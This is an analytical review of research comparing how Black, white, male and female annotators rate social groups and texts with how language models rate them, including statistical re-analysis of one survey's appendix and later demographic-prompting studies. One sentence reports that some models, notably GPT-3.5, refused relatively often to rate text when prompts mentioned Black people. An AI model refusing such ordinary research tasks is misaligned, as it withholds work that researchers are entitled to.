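Annotators with different opinions of a group can still agree on how society sees it. Devine (1989) distinguishes knowing a stereotype from endorsing it. Everyone who grows up in a society learns its common stereotypes, including people who reject them and members of the stereotyped groups.

In the survey by Fiske and colleagues, annotators' ethnicity and gender rarely affected their ratings. Black, Latino, Asian and white Americans also give similar answers when psychologists ask where society places racial groups on a scale from inferior to superior, but they agree less about how American each group seems. Compared with white annotators, Black annotators report that society sees both Black people and white people as less American.

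People disagree somewhat about how society views a group, partly because they use their own beliefs as a guide to what others think. *Personal Beliefs and Cultural Stereotypes About Racial Characteristics* (Krueger, 1996) asked Black and white participants for their own views of the two groups and for the predominant cultural view. Participants agreed substantially with one another on both questions, but their own beliefs predicted what they thought the culture believed, even after Krueger controlled for the average answers to both questions. For instance, someone who considers Black people trustworthy is somewhat more likely than other annotators to report that society does too.

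If Black and white annotators hold different personal beliefs, this tendency will make some of that difference appear in a survey of perceived social views. Asking annotators to answer for society probably narrows the gap between the groups without removing it.

Krueger also found that both Black and white participants underestimated how favourably the other group rated them. This fits the tendency to overestimate other people's prejudice, although those ratings may have been kinder than the raters' real opinions.

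### Why annotator groups differ

The most familiar explanation is that people favour their own group. This fits the Cincinnati survey well, but it doesn't explain why white students rated Black people at least as positively as their own group. Status might affect how strongly people favour their own group. Brauer (2001) cites research in which members of groups that did better on a task showed more of this favouritism than members of groups that did worse. But white students, the higher-status group, favoured their own group less than Black students did, so higher status doesn't always have this effect.

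Annotators also differ in how well they know the groups they rate. Black and white students at the University of Colorado reported, on a scale from 1 to 7, how well they had known members of the other group before university. Black students averaged 6.19 and white students 3.52. Even though Black students had much more contact, their ratings of white students were more stereotyped than white students' ratings of Black students.

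Familiarity seems to affect how much detail people see in a group. Coleman, Jussim and Kelley (1995) found that Black participants had more complex views of Black people than of white people. According to one theory, complex views should lead to moderate ratings, because someone who knows many different things about a group is less swayed by any one of them. In a second experiment, however, Black participants judged Black job applicants more extremely. Familiarity with a group therefore doesn't reliably predict which annotators will rate it more moderately.

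Differences in how people use a scale can look like differences in belief. Judd and colleagues measured the strength of a stereotype as the average percentage for attributes that fit it minus the average for attributes that don't. In the first study, this gap was 1.7 times as large for Black students as for white students when they rated Black people, and 1.6 times as large when they rated white people. Black students may have held stronger stereotypes of both groups or just given answers further from the middle of the scale.

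The Cincinnati results are harder to explain by a general habit of using more of the scale. Black participants' gap was 1.2 times as large as white participants' when rating Black people, but 2.0 times as large when rating white people. A general habit should have widened both gaps by a similar proportion, so at least some of the difference must depend on which group people were rating.

The last explanation is that some annotators are less willing to state a stereotype. White Americans may face more criticism for speaking badly of Black people than Black Americans do for speaking badly of white people, so white annotators may have more reason to soften their answers. Judd and colleagues take this possibility seriously, but they reject the idea that the white students deliberately hid their views, because the question about warmth of feeling was the easiest to fake and yet was the only one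 on which white students favoured their own group.

A third study measured the reaction times of 65 white students. They saw "Blacks" or "Whites" on a screen for half a second, followed by a word such as "ambitious" or "violent", and had to decide as quickly as possible whether the word could ever describe the group.

| Average time to answer "yes", in milliseconds | After "Blacks" | After "Whites" |
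|---|---|---|
| Positive words | 930 | 917 |
| Negative words | 1,037 | 975 |
| Difference | 107 | 58 |

Judd and colleagues interpret the larger difference after "Blacks" as a sign of more positive associations with Black people. They argue that the students could hardly have faked this difference, because they would have had to guess the test's purpose within about four minutes and then delay the right answers.

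This argument is less convincing than it first appears because the effect comes almost entirely from the students' slowness to agree that negative words could describe Black people. They were not faster to link positive words with Black people. A student who feels uneasy about saying that Black people can be violent may hesitate without meaning to deceive the researchers. The result is therefore consistent with either a sincere positive view or caution.

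Judd and colleagues prefer a milder explanation, that many white students had been taught to ignore race and had come to believe they should, while Black students had learned to value their racial identity. To test this, they showed 30 students' descriptions of the two groups to 32 new readers, half Black and half white, who rated from 1 to 7 how far each writer thought Black people should assimilate into white culture. The average rating was 4.04 for white writers and 3.09 for Black writers. Black and white readers gave similar ratings, and the difference remained when readers didn't know the writer's race. This supports the claim that Black and white students thought differently about race, but it doesn't show that this difference caused their different trait ratings.

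Some people decline to rate racial groups at all. The Opportunity Agenda's *Perceptions of and by Black Men* describes a 2010 survey in which the National Opinion Research Center asked people to rate racial groups on seven-point scales. For intelligence and work ethic, the most common response was to opt out of rating Black or white people. Among those who answered, more described white people as intelligent than described Black people as intelligent. If annotator groups opt out at different rates, their averages may differ even when their members hold the same range of beliefs, because each average includes only the people who answered.

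## A model compared with Black, white, male and female annotators

An appendix to the survey by Cao and colleagues is the most direct evidence on whether a model's trait ratings match some annotators better than others. It splits the ratings given to women, men, white people and Black people by the annotators' race, and splits the white annotators' ratings further by gender. It also reports how closely the model's ratings agree with those of each annotator group across almost all of the 25 target groups. Some of the differences are large, but some of the figures are based on very few annotators.

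All of these ratings are perceived social views, so they show what annotators think American society believes, not what they believe themselves.

### Ratings by Black and white annotators

In each cell, the first number is white annotators' average rating on the 0–100 slider and the second is Black annotators' average.

| Trait | Women | Men | White people | Black people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| powerful | 46.8, 61.0 | 81.4, 93.0 | 80.7, 73.8 | 37.1, 56.6 |
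| high status | 44.9, 67.8 | 76.3, 86.0 | 78.6, 74.3 | 25.5, 49.3 |
| dominating | 34.3, 56.0 | 84.8, 94.0 | 72.6, 72.5 | 26.3, 55.3 |
| wealthy | 55.2, 59.0 | 67.7, 91.0 | 76.6, 76.8 | 28.8, 40.6 |
| confident | 57.3, 82.3 | 78.3, 85.0 | 77.4, 69.7 | 54.7, 75.9 |
| competitive | 53.8, 54.0 | 75.5, 57.0 | 79.3, 80.5 | 49.9, 76.3 |
| modern | 61.8, 64.8 | 53.3, 67.0 | 60.8, 80.3 | 31.7, 53.7 |
| science-oriented | 59.9, 35.5 | 56.1, 65.0 | 52.8, 81.8 | 27.0, 21.7 |
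| alternative | 55.3, 66.0 | 46.7, 62.0 | 47.1, 52.5 | 44.2, 57.9 |
| liberal | 61.7, 71.3 | 40.8, 82.0 | 43.0, 71.5 | 56.8, 67.7 |
| trustworthy | 52.2, 78.5 | 50.9, 57.0 | 58.2, 62.8 | 29.9, 46.9 |
| sincere | 52.4, 78.5 | 45.3, 61.0 | 56.6, 62.3 | 37.4, 42.7 |
| warm | 53.8, 87.5 | 42.3, 66.0 | 56.8, 50.7 | 53.0, 58.3 |
| benevolent | 64.3, 78.3 | 39.7, 38.0 | 54.2, 35.5 | 31.4, 49.7 |
| likable | 65.5, 85.0 | 59.7, 59.0 | 59.1, 49.3 | 40.3, 62.1 |
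| altruistic | 50.1, 80.8 | 42.8, 77.0 | 50.6, 59.8 | 47.5, 39.6 |

White and Black annotators largely agree about white people's agency. Across the six agency traits, which include "powerful" and "competitive", white annotators gave white people an average rating of 77.5 and Black annotators gave them 74.6. They disagree much more about Black people, whom white annotators rated 37.1 and Black annotators rated 59.0.

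Black annotators report a much smaller racial gap in how society sees people than white annotators do. On agency, white annotators report that white people are 40.5 points ahead of Black people, while Black annotators report a 15.6-point lead. On the six communion traits, from "trustworthy" to "altruistic", white annotators report a gap of 16.0 points and Black annotators report 3.5.

This result suggests that people who face a prejudice don't always report more of it. White annotators may overestimate other Americans' prejudice, or both groups' own opinions may affect their answers, but the ratings can't show which.

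### Ratings by white men and white women

Cao and colleagues don't split the Black annotators by gender, so "male" and "female" in this appendix mean white men and white women. Hispanic annotators, about a quarter of the sample, have no separate table. The next table shows some of the larger differences and some in the opposite direction.

| Target group and trait | White men | White women |
|---|---|---|
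| Women, powerful | 37.5 | 48.1 |
| Women, likable | 50.5 | 67.7 |
| Women, dominating | 42.0 | 33.2 |
| Women, competitive | 61.0 | 52.8 |
| Men, competitive | 83.3 | 67.7 |
| Black people, wealthy | 12.5 | 38.1 |
| Black people, trustworthy | 32.5 | 28.4 |
| White people, modern | 76.8 | 51.0 |

Cao and colleagues conclude from the power ratings that women see themselves as more powerful than men see women. This overstates the result, because participants were asked about society's view rather than their own. The pattern also doesn't hold for every agency trait, since white women gave women lower scores than white men did for being dominating and competitive.

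White men and white women also rate Black people differently. White women rated Black people's wealth at 38.1 on average, much closer to Black annotators' 40.6 than to white men's 12.5. Averaging white men and women together can hide a gap as wide as many of those between Black and white annotators.

### Do Black and white annotators agree about men and women?

Of the four target groups, Black and white annotators differ most in their ratings of women. Over the 16 traits, the average gap between their ratings, ignoring its direction, is 17.9 points for women, 16.2 for Black people, 15.0 for men and 9.8 for white people. These figures, from Cao and colleagues' own tables, don't support their remark that the overall scores for men and women are similar across white and Black annotators.

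Averaged over all 16 traits, white annotators rate women 54.3 and men 58.9, while Black annotators rate women 69.1 and men 71.3, so the remark doesn't hold if it refers to average ratings rather than individual traits. It might also refer to how well the model agrees with each annotator group. That reading fits the ratings of women, where Kendall's tau (a measure of how far two rankings agree) is -0.03 with white annotators and -0.06 with Black annotators, but not the ratings of men, where the values are 0.22 and -0.13.

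### How many people gave the ratings

The appendix doesn't list how many annotators of each kind rated each target group, but in several cases the number can be inferred from the decimals in the averages. If sliders record whole numbers, an average over two people ends in .0 or .5, and an average over four ends in .0, .25, .5 or .75, which round to .0, .3, .5 and .8.

All 16 of the Black annotators' averages for men are whole numbers. With two raters, the chance of this would be about one in 65,000. The column for men in the first table therefore almost certainly shows the answers of one Black participant, who thought society sees men as liberal (82) and altruistic (77).

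The same reasoning implies that four Black annotators and two white men rated women. The other counts in the table come from the decimals and from where each white average falls between the averages of white men and white women. All these counts are inferences, not published figures.

| Target group | Black annotators | White men | White women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 4 | 2 | 14 |
| Men | 1 | 6 | 6 |
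| Black people | 7 | 4 | 7 |

This table omits ratings of white people because the figures are inconsistent. For six of the 16 traits, the average from all white annotators falls outside the range between the averages from white men and white women. White people's warmth, for example, averages 55.6 among white men and 51.4 among white women, but 56.8 among all white annotators. That could happen if some white annotators were in neither gender table. The appendix lists 50.6% of white annotators as male and 40.4% as female, which leaves 9%, but it also reports that none gave another gender.

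One figure for women has the same problem. White annotators' average for "science-oriented" is 59.9, which is higher than both the white men's average (46.0) and the white women's (58.5). With two men and 14 women, the combined average would be 56.9, so 59.9 may be a misprint.

With so few annotators, chance alone can produce large gaps. If ratings have a standard deviation of 21 points, as Kurdi's survey suggests, the 17-point gap between Black and white annotators on Black people's trustworthiness has a margin of error of about 20 points. On the same assumption, the 10.6-point gap between white men and white women on women's power has a margin of about 31 points.

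A comparison over all 16 traits is more informative than one over a single trait. If two annotator groups of sizes *m* and *n* held identical views, the average gap between them, ignoring direction, would be about

$$0.8\times 21\times\sqrt{\frac{1}{m}+\frac{1}{n}}$$

The table compares this with the gaps in the survey.

| Target group | Black and white annotators: actual gap | Expected from chance | White men and white women: actual gap | Expected from chance |
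|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 17.9 | 9.4 | 6.8 | 12.7 |
| Men | 15.0 | 17.4 | 7.6 | 9.7 |
| Black people | 16.2 | 8.1 | 9.4 | 10.5 |

Ratings by white men and white women differ by no more than chance would produce, so they are no evidence that gender matters among white annotators. The ratings also don't show that Black and white annotators disagree about men. But when the group being rated is women or Black people, the gap between Black and white annotators is about twice what chance would produce.

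Black annotators gave women higher scores than white annotators did on 15 of the 16 traits. This is the best evidence in the appendix for a real difference between annotator groups, but it is still not strong. Someone who gives high scores on one trait often gives them on others, so a couple of generous raters in a group of four or seven could shift the group's scores on all the traits.

### The model's agreement with each annotator group

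The appendix compares each annotator group's averages with a model's scores. The model is unnamed but is presumably RoBERTa with the sensitivity test, the combination that did best in the main comparison. The overall correlations are 0.187 for white annotators and 0.151 for Black annotators. Among white annotators, they are 0.177 for men and 0.164 for women.

If these figures are Kendall's tau values, the model orders 59% of pairs the same way as white annotators and 58% the same way as Black annotators. The results for individual target groups vary far more.

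| Target group | Black annotators | White annotators | White men | White women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elderly people | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Asian people | 0.56 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Black people | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| Hispanic people | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| Immigrants | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| White people | -0.13 | 0.08 | -0.18 | 0.22 |
| Wealthy people | -0.60 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
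| Cis people | -0.84 | 0.09 | -0.02 | 0.17 |
| Muslims | none | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.28 |

The blank for Muslims probably means that no Black participant rated them. The most extreme value, -0.84 for cis people (people who are not transgender), means that the model and the Black annotators put about 92% of trait pairs in opposite orders.

This value is more than four standard deviations below the average for two unrelated rankings of 16 traits, so ordinary noise can't easily explain it. More likely, one or two people gave these ratings and understood the question in an unusual way, perhaps because they were unfamiliar with the word "cis". In any case, it would be unwise to read the value as a finding about how Black Americans think society sees cis people.

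These extreme values matter for the overall comparison because the overall correlations are not simple averages of the target groups' values. Simple averages give a different result. Cao and colleagues don't explain how they calculated the overall correlations, but they may have pooled the ratings of all the target groups.

| Annotators | Published overall correlation | Average over target groups |
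|---|---|---|
| White | 0.187 | 0.193 |
| White men | 0.177 | 0.155 |
| White women | 0.164 | 0.183 |
| Black | 0.151 | 0.084 |

The model agrees slightly better with white men than with white women in the published figures, but slightly better with white women in the simple averages. A model's default profile is the annotator group it matches best when the prompt names no group, and this shouldn't depend on the choice between published figures and simple averages.

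The gap between the model's agreement with white annotators and its agreement with Black annotators grows from 0.04 to 0.11 with simple averages, but wealthy people and cis people account for about 60% of the larger gap. Without those two groups and Muslims, the averages are 0.157 for Black annotators and 0.203 for white annotators. The evidence that the model agrees more with white annotators looks even weaker when target groups are counted, since it agrees better with white annotators on 13 groups and with Black annotators on ten, with one tie.

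Black people are among those ten, so the appendix does not support the idea that the model has learned a specifically white account of how society sees Black people. The first column of figures below shows how well Black and white annotators agree with each other, measured by Kendall's tau between the two groups' averages and calculated from the published ratings.

| Target group | Black annotators with white annotators | Model with Black annotators | Model with white annotators |
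|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| Men | 0.36 | -0.13 | 0.22 |
| White people | 0.32 | -0.13 | 0.08 |
| Women | 0.13 | -0.06 | -0.03 |

The model's ranking of traits for Black people agrees with Black annotators' ranking almost as well as white annotators' ranking does, partly because Black people were one of the four groups that Cao and colleagues used to choose the test sentences. For women, the two groups of annotators put only 57% of trait pairs in the same order, so no model could agree closely with both, and this model's failure to match either is only weak evidence of what it has learned.

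### Why larger groups of annotators give higher correlations

White annotators as a whole agree with the model better (0.187) than either white men (0.177) or white women (0.164). This may be because combining the two groups doubles the number of people, and averages over more people contain less noise. If the figures measured only how close each group's views are to the model's, one would expect the combined group to fall between the other two.

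Psychologists calculate this effect with the Spearman-Brown formula. Reliability is the share of the variation in ratings that reflects a common opinion instead of individual differences and carelessness. If one annotator's ratings have reliability *r*, the average of *k* annotators has reliability

$$R_k=\frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}$$

Noise in the human ratings lowers their correlation with a model's scores. If the correlation would be *c* with perfectly reliable human ratings, the correlation that researchers actually observe is about

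$$c_k=c\sqrt{R_k}$$

Suppose one annotator's ratings have a reliability of 0.3, and the model's true correlation with every annotator group is 0.20. In a typical set of 20 annotators, about 11 are white. Their average rating has a reliability of 3.3/4 = 0.825, with a square root of 0.91, so the observed correlation would be 0.20 × 0.91 = 0.18. About three of the 20 are Black. Their average rating has a reliability of 0.9/1.6 = 0.56, with a square root of 0.75, so the observed correlation would be 0.20 × 0.75 = 0.15.

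The table repeats the calculation for every annotator group. The annotator counts come from the survey's overall demographic shares, so they are averages over all target groups.

| Annotators | Typical number | Predicted correlation | Published correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 20 | 0.189 | 0.199 |
| White | 11.1 | 0.182 | 0.187 |
| White men | 5.6 | 0.168 | 0.177 |
| White women | 4.5 | 0.162 | 0.164 |
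| Black | 3.0 | 0.150 | 0.151 |

The published correlations fall in the order of group size, and the predictions are all within 0.01 of the published values. The pattern could therefore arise even if the model matched every annotator group equally well.

This doesn't prove that the gap arose that way. The values 0.3 and 0.20 are assumptions, and different ones fit less well. With a single-annotator reliability of 0.6, for example, the predicted gap between Black and white annotators is 0.013, about a third of the published gap. That reliability is probably too high for this task, since Mahmud and colleagues found agreement of about 0.55 even when people rated profiles designed to be easy to tell apart. But nobody has published the reliability for this survey.

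The formula is also only approximate here, because it applies to Pearson's correlation, not Kendall's tau. For small correlations between normally distributed scores, tau is about 0.64 times Pearson's correlation, so noise should shrink both by about the same proportion. This would not hold if slider ratings bunched at the middle or the ends of the scale. The formula also assumes that annotators make independent errors and are equally reliable.

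### What a sound test would need

Researchers could remove the effect of group size without collecting new ratings, because Cao and colleagues released their dataset. For each target group with at least three Black annotators, they could draw three Black and three white annotators at random, calculate the model's agreement with each set, and repeat the process many times. The comparison would be fair but imprecise, and it would leave out target groups with too few Black annotators, such as men.

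A new survey would need equal numbers of annotators from each annotator group for every target group. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of *d* points in the average rating on one trait, at the usual 5% significance level, it would need about

$$n=\frac{15.7\,s^2}{d^2}$$

annotators from each group, where *s* is the standard deviation of individual ratings. With *s* at 21 points, a 10-point gap requires about 70 annotators from each group, and a 5-point gap requires about 280. Seventy would also be enough for the comparison with a model. If one annotator's reliability is 0.3, the average of 70 has a reliability of 0.97, and noise would lower a correlation of 0.20 only to 0.197.

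Such a survey would be affordable. Suppose it compared Black women, Black men, white women and white men, and 70 people from each of these four groups rated each target group. If each person rated four of the 25 target groups, the survey would need 1,750 participants who pass the quality checks. If 46% failed, as in the original survey, the researchers would have to recruit about 3,250 people. Paying them $2 each would cost $6,500 before the website's fees. Recruiting enough Black participants might be more difficult than covering this cost.

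More annotators would make the ratings of these 25 groups more precise without making the groups more representative. Even with perfect human ratings, an average tau over 25 groups and 16 traits would have a standard error of about 0.04 as an estimate for social groups in general. Claims that a model's ratings match one annotator group's more closely overall would therefore need more target groups as well as more annotators.

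### Later studies

Later comparisons of models' and people's ratings of social groups have mostly used one pooled human average. In Ostrow and Lopez's study, about 52 women and 42 men rated every target group, so each annotator group was far larger than in the 2022 survey, but they report only combined results. They recorded no demographic details besides age range and gender, so nobody can split their ratings by race.

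Giskard balanced its panel by gender, but splitting the ratings would leave only about four men and four women per association. The panel was also mostly white, with fewer than one rating per association, on average, from a non-white participant. Giskard chose a uniform panel deliberately, arguing that annotators from groups with opposing views of a stereotype would give widely scattered ratings that weaken the signal. That is a fair reason not to average ratings across a mixed panel, but researchers can still recruit one and report each group's average separately.

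Tanaka, Sasano and Takeda (2024), in *Are Social Sentiments Inherent in LLMs?*, used human ratings split by race, though they measured feelings instead of traits. The ratings came from a 2019 Pew Research Center survey in which Asian, Black, Hispanic and white Americans rated their feelings towards one another from 0 to 100. The researchers asked five models questions such as "In the U.S., do Asian people like Black people?" and used a sentiment analysis program to score the positive and negative words in the answers.

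Four groups each rated three others, giving only 12 pairs to compare. The correlations ranged from 0.01 for Vicuna, a small open model, to 0.57 for GPT-4, and none was statistically significant. Each correlation covers all 12 pairs, so it can't show whether a model describes Black people's feelings more accurately than white people's. Tanaka and colleagues had only three pairs for each group of raters, far too few to test this.

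*Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* describes a study that planned for a comparison between groups by screening participants to recruit similar numbers of Straattaal speakers and non-speakers. After excluding people who reported distractions, the researchers had 83 participants. Both before the experiment and at the end, the researchers asked participants whether they spoke Straattaal, and 21 people gave inconsistent answers. Some may have thought that only speakers could take part, and others may have changed their minds about what counts as Straattaal after seeing examples. Whether someone speaks a variety is probably more open to interpretation than race or gender, but these inconsistent answers are a reason to ask about group membership twice before sorting annotators by it.

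## Which annotators models match when judging text, and whether naming a group helps

The largest comparisons between models and particular annotator groups use ratings of texts instead of trait ratings. Annotators rate how offensive a Reddit comment is, how polite an email is or how intimate a tweet is. These datasets record each annotator's race and gender and contain thousands of ratings from Black annotators, whereas the survey by Cao and colleagues had only a handful for each target group.

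This evidence bears on trait ratings only indirectly, because someone who calls a comment offensive is giving a personal reaction, not reporting how society sees a group. A model's ratings could match white annotators' ratings of how rude a comment is without matching their ratings of how trustworthy different groups seem. But the studies do test, with far more data, whether models match some groups more closely by default and whether naming a group in the prompt brings a model's ratings closer to that group's.

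### The gap between white and Black annotators

*Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments* (Sun, Choi and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, on POPQUORN, a dataset of about 45,000 ratings by a representative sample of Americans. The models rated the offensiveness of comments and the politeness of emails on a scale from 1 to 5. For each text, the researchers measured the gap between the model's rating and the average rating from each annotator group.

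For most models, this error was smaller for white annotators than for Black or Asian annotators on both tasks. Gender mattered much less. Most models were slightly closer to women's politeness ratings, and only one of the nine showed a significant gender gap on offensiveness.

The racial gap may be partly an artefact of sample size. Fewer than nine people rated a typical comment, and only about one of them was Black, so the averages for Black annotators are noisier, as they were in the survey by Cao and colleagues.

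*Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (Schäfer, Combs and colleagues, 2024) avoided this problem by comparing GPT-4o and Claude with individual annotators instead of group averages. It used the same dataset, with three ratings per text. Black annotators' ratings were still further from the models' than white annotators' were, by 0.19 to 0.22 points for offensiveness and 0.14 to 0.15 for politeness. Asian annotators showed no significant difference from white annotators, so the Asian gap that Sun and colleagues found may be due more to noise. This method doesn't rule out the possibility that a group's ratings are further from a model's because its members disagree more with one another.

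Schäfer and colleagues found no significant effect of gender. For offensiveness, the distance between the models' ratings and the annotators' grew by about 0.01 points per year of annotator age, so a 40-year age difference had roughly twice the effect of the difference between Black and white annotators. On politeness, the models were 0.34 to 0.57 points further from annotators who hadn't finished high school than from others, but this group supplied only 76 of about 11,000 ratings. Demographics explained little of the variation overall, and the researchers concluded that neither model had one clear default profile.

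Results from one dataset may not hold in another. *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions* (Alipour, Sen and colleagues, 2024) therefore combines five datasets with 219,359 ratings in total. Three cover offensiveness and two hate speech. The table shows how well GPT-4o mini's ratings correlated with each racial group's average ratings.

| Dataset | White | Black | Asian | Hispanic |
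|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators with Attitudes | 0.80 | 0.72 | – | – |
| Measuring Hate Speech | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| NLPositionality | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| POPQUORN | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.48 | – |
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.61 |

The white–Black gap was the only one consistent across all five datasets, for both this model and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Both models agreed less with Hispanic annotators than with white annotators in two datasets, and more in a third. They agreed more with women than with men in four datasets, and more with men in the fifth.

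Noise probably explains some of the white–Black gap here too. The gap is 0.08 in Annotators with Attitudes, where about a third of the annotators are Black, and 0.25 in POPQUORN, where about 13% are. But the smallest gap, 0.05, is in Measuring Hate Speech, where 9% are Black, so group size can't be the whole explanation.

### What else affects agreement

Alipour and colleagues then asked how much an annotator's race and gender explain whether the model gives exactly the same label as the annotator, which it did for about 60% of ratings. They used regressions to predict these matches and measured the fit with a pseudo-R², which is 0 for a regression that explains nothing and rises as the fit improves.

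A regression with race, gender and the dataset had a pseudo-R² of only 0.015. Adding the annotator's label and three confounders (factors that can create or hide an apparent effect of race or gender) raised it to 0.213.

The first confounder is the difficulty of the text, measured by how widely annotators' labels are spread. If a share $p_k$ of the annotators chose option *k* out of *K*, then

$$\text{difficulty}=-\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k\log(Kp_k)$$

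With five options, difficulty is -1.61 if all annotators chose the same one and 0 if their labels were spread evenly. Models matched annotators less often on difficult texts. If one annotator group receives more of these texts, a model will seem to match that group less well.

Sensitivity is an annotator's rank among the people who rated the same text, from least to most offended. Models matched sensitive annotators more often. Alipour and colleagues had expected this because developers train models to discourage offensive content. A dataset that happens to include some very sensitive women could therefore make a model seem to match women in general more closely than it does.

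Agreement measures how close an annotator's label is to the average for their own race or gender. Someone who gives a comment a 4 when their group's average is 2.5 has an agreement of -1.5. Models more often matched annotators whose labels were close to their group's average. Agreement is less reliable for small groups. If the average includes the annotator's own label, the only Black person to rate a text automatically has a perfect agreement of 0.

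The white–Black gap remains after accounting for these factors. The odds of a match were about 7% lower for Black annotators than for white annotators in the first regression, and about 11% lower in the second. If a white annotator has a 60% chance of a match, 11% lower odds give a Black annotator a chance of about 57%. The gap is consistent but small compared with the differences between individual texts and between individual people.

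The 0.015 figure includes differences between datasets, so race and gender alone explain even less. The 0.213 figure partly reflects information available only after the ratings are collected, because sensitivity and agreement both depend on the annotator's own label, and the regression also includes that label directly.

### The earth mover's distance

Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, compared models with the full spread of each group's ratings instead of an average. They tested 23 models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama, Ministral, OLMo and Qwen families. Eleven were base models, trained only to predict text, and 12 were instruction-tuned to follow requests. The human ratings came from DEMO, a dataset Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues assembled for *Beyond Demographics* (2025). The study used 7,210 texts from DEMO, which 971 annotators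 had rated for intimacy, offensiveness or politeness.

One of their examples shows why averages aren't enough. Four men and four women rated the offensiveness of a Reddit comment that attacks politicians for telling women what to do with their bodies. The table gives the share of people who chose each answer and the probability that Llama 3.1 70B assigned to it.

| | Not at all | Barely | Somewhat | Moderately | Very |
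|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Women | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Llama, no group named | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.01 |
| Llama, told it is a man | 0.12 | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Llama, told it is a woman | 0.84 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

The men and the women both average 2.5 on a scale from 1 to 5. But the men all chose one of two neighbouring answers, while the women disagreed sharply with each other.

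The earth mover's distance captures this difference. If each set of ratings is a row of piles of earth, the distance is the least work needed to turn one row into the other, counting both how much earth moves and how many steps it moves. For answers in a fixed order, there is a simple formula. Let $P_k$ be the total probability that the model gives to the first *k* answers, and $Q_k$ the share of the group who chose one of them. With *K* answers, the distance is

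$$\text{EMD}=|P_1-Q_1|+|P_2-Q_2|+\cdots+|P_{K-1}-Q_{K-1}|$$

When the prompt names no group, Llama's running totals from $P_1$ to $P_4$ are 0, 0.07, 0.47 and 0.99. The men's are 0, 0.50, 1 and 1. The gaps are 0, 0.43, 0.53 and 0.01, which add up to 0.97, so the model's ratings have to move almost one full step on average to match the men's.

Occhipinti and colleagues convert the distance into a score from 0 to 1, where 1 is a perfect match:

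$$s=1-\frac{\text{EMD}}{K-1}$$

Here the score is 1 − 0.97/4 = 0.76. When the prompt tells the model that it is a man, the distance falls from 0.97 to 0.35 and the score rises to 0.91. For women, the score rises only from 0.64 to 0.67. The model put 84% of its probability on "not at all", which half the women chose, and almost none on the answers the other half gave.

### The default profile

When the prompt named no group, all the base models and most of the instruction-tuned models matched white annotators better than Black or Asian annotators. The average white–Black gap in the score was 0.089 for base models (about 0.36 steps on the five-point scale) and 0.047 for instruction-tuned models (about 0.19 steps).

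Across the three tasks combined, every model was also closest to college-educated annotators. Models were not consistently closer to annotators of any one gender, with average gaps below 0.01. Base models were generally closest to the oldest annotators, while most instruction-tuned models were closest to the youngest.

A default profile of white, college-educated annotators is therefore a fair summary of the averages, but there are exceptions among the instruction-tuned models. On offensiveness, the white–Black gap fell to 0.023, and three of the 12 models matched Black annotators at least as well as white annotators. Nine of the 12 were closest to people with a high-school education or less. On politeness, half the models matched Asian annotators better than any other racial group. A model's default profile can evidently depend on what it is rating, so we can't tell from these results which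 annotators the same model would match on trait ratings.

### Correcting for unequal numbers of annotators

The number of people from each group who rated a text affects the scores above, more for base models than for instruction-tuned ones. The table gives an example in which a group's members are evenly divided among the five answers. It compares two invented predictions with the ratings of the whole group and with the rating of one randomly chosen member.

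| Model's prediction | Score against the whole group | Average score against one member |
|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly over the five answers | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Entirely on the middle answer | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The first model describes the group perfectly, but its score falls to 0.6 when only one member has rated the text. The second model's score doesn't change. Base models usually give spread-out predictions like the first model's, while instruction-tuned models concentrate their predictions on one or two answers. Because Black and Asian annotators were often the only members of their group to rate a text, base models would seem to match them poorly even if their predictions were equally good for every group.

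To correct for this, Occhipinti and colleagues kept one random rating per group for each text, recalculated the gaps and averaged the results over 20 repetitions. For base models, the gaps shrank greatly and a few changed direction, so most of the original gaps must have come from the number of annotators. The figure of 0.089 is therefore a poor guide to how base models treat Black annotators.

The racial gaps also shrank for instruction-tuned models, but every one still matched white annotators better. A second check gave a model credit only if its most probable answer was also the group's most common one, so a spread-out prediction had no advantage. The instruction-tuned models' racial gaps were mostly larger on this measure. Together with the individual-level results from Schäfer and colleagues, this is good evidence that the gap is real for these models, though its exact size is uncertain.

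### Naming a group in the prompt

Demographic prompting, which asks a model to answer as, or for, a member of another group, is an obvious remedy if the model's default ratings are closest to those of white annotators. Sun and colleagues tried it with questions such as "How offensive does a White person think the following text is?" Naming the group brought GPT-3.5's offensiveness ratings closer to those of Black annotators but had no effect on GPT-4's, and it moved both models' politeness ratings further from those of Black annotators. Some models, particularly GPT-3.5, also refused to answer relatively often, especially when the prompt mentioned Black people.

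A change in a model's ratings doesn't prove that it reflects the group's point of view. To test this, Schäfer and colleagues also tried placebo prompts, which gave the model irrelevant details such as a zodiac sign, a house number and a favourite colour. These details changed the ratings too, sometimes by more than demographic details did. The researchers still considered the demographic effects more systematic, because the placebo effects hardly varied from one detail to another. But many of the demographic differences were small. On average, GPT-4o's offensiveness ratings changed by 0.18 points with a white profile and by 0.22 with a Black one. These figures ignore direction, so they don't show whether the new ratings were closer to those of the group in the prompt.

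Occhipinti and colleagues tested whether naming a group helps. They gave each model a profile, such as "In terms of race or ethnicity, you are White", and calculated how much it changed the score for that group. Profiles improved the average score for 10 of the 11 base models. They helped five of the 12 instruction-tuned models, hurt five and made no difference to two.

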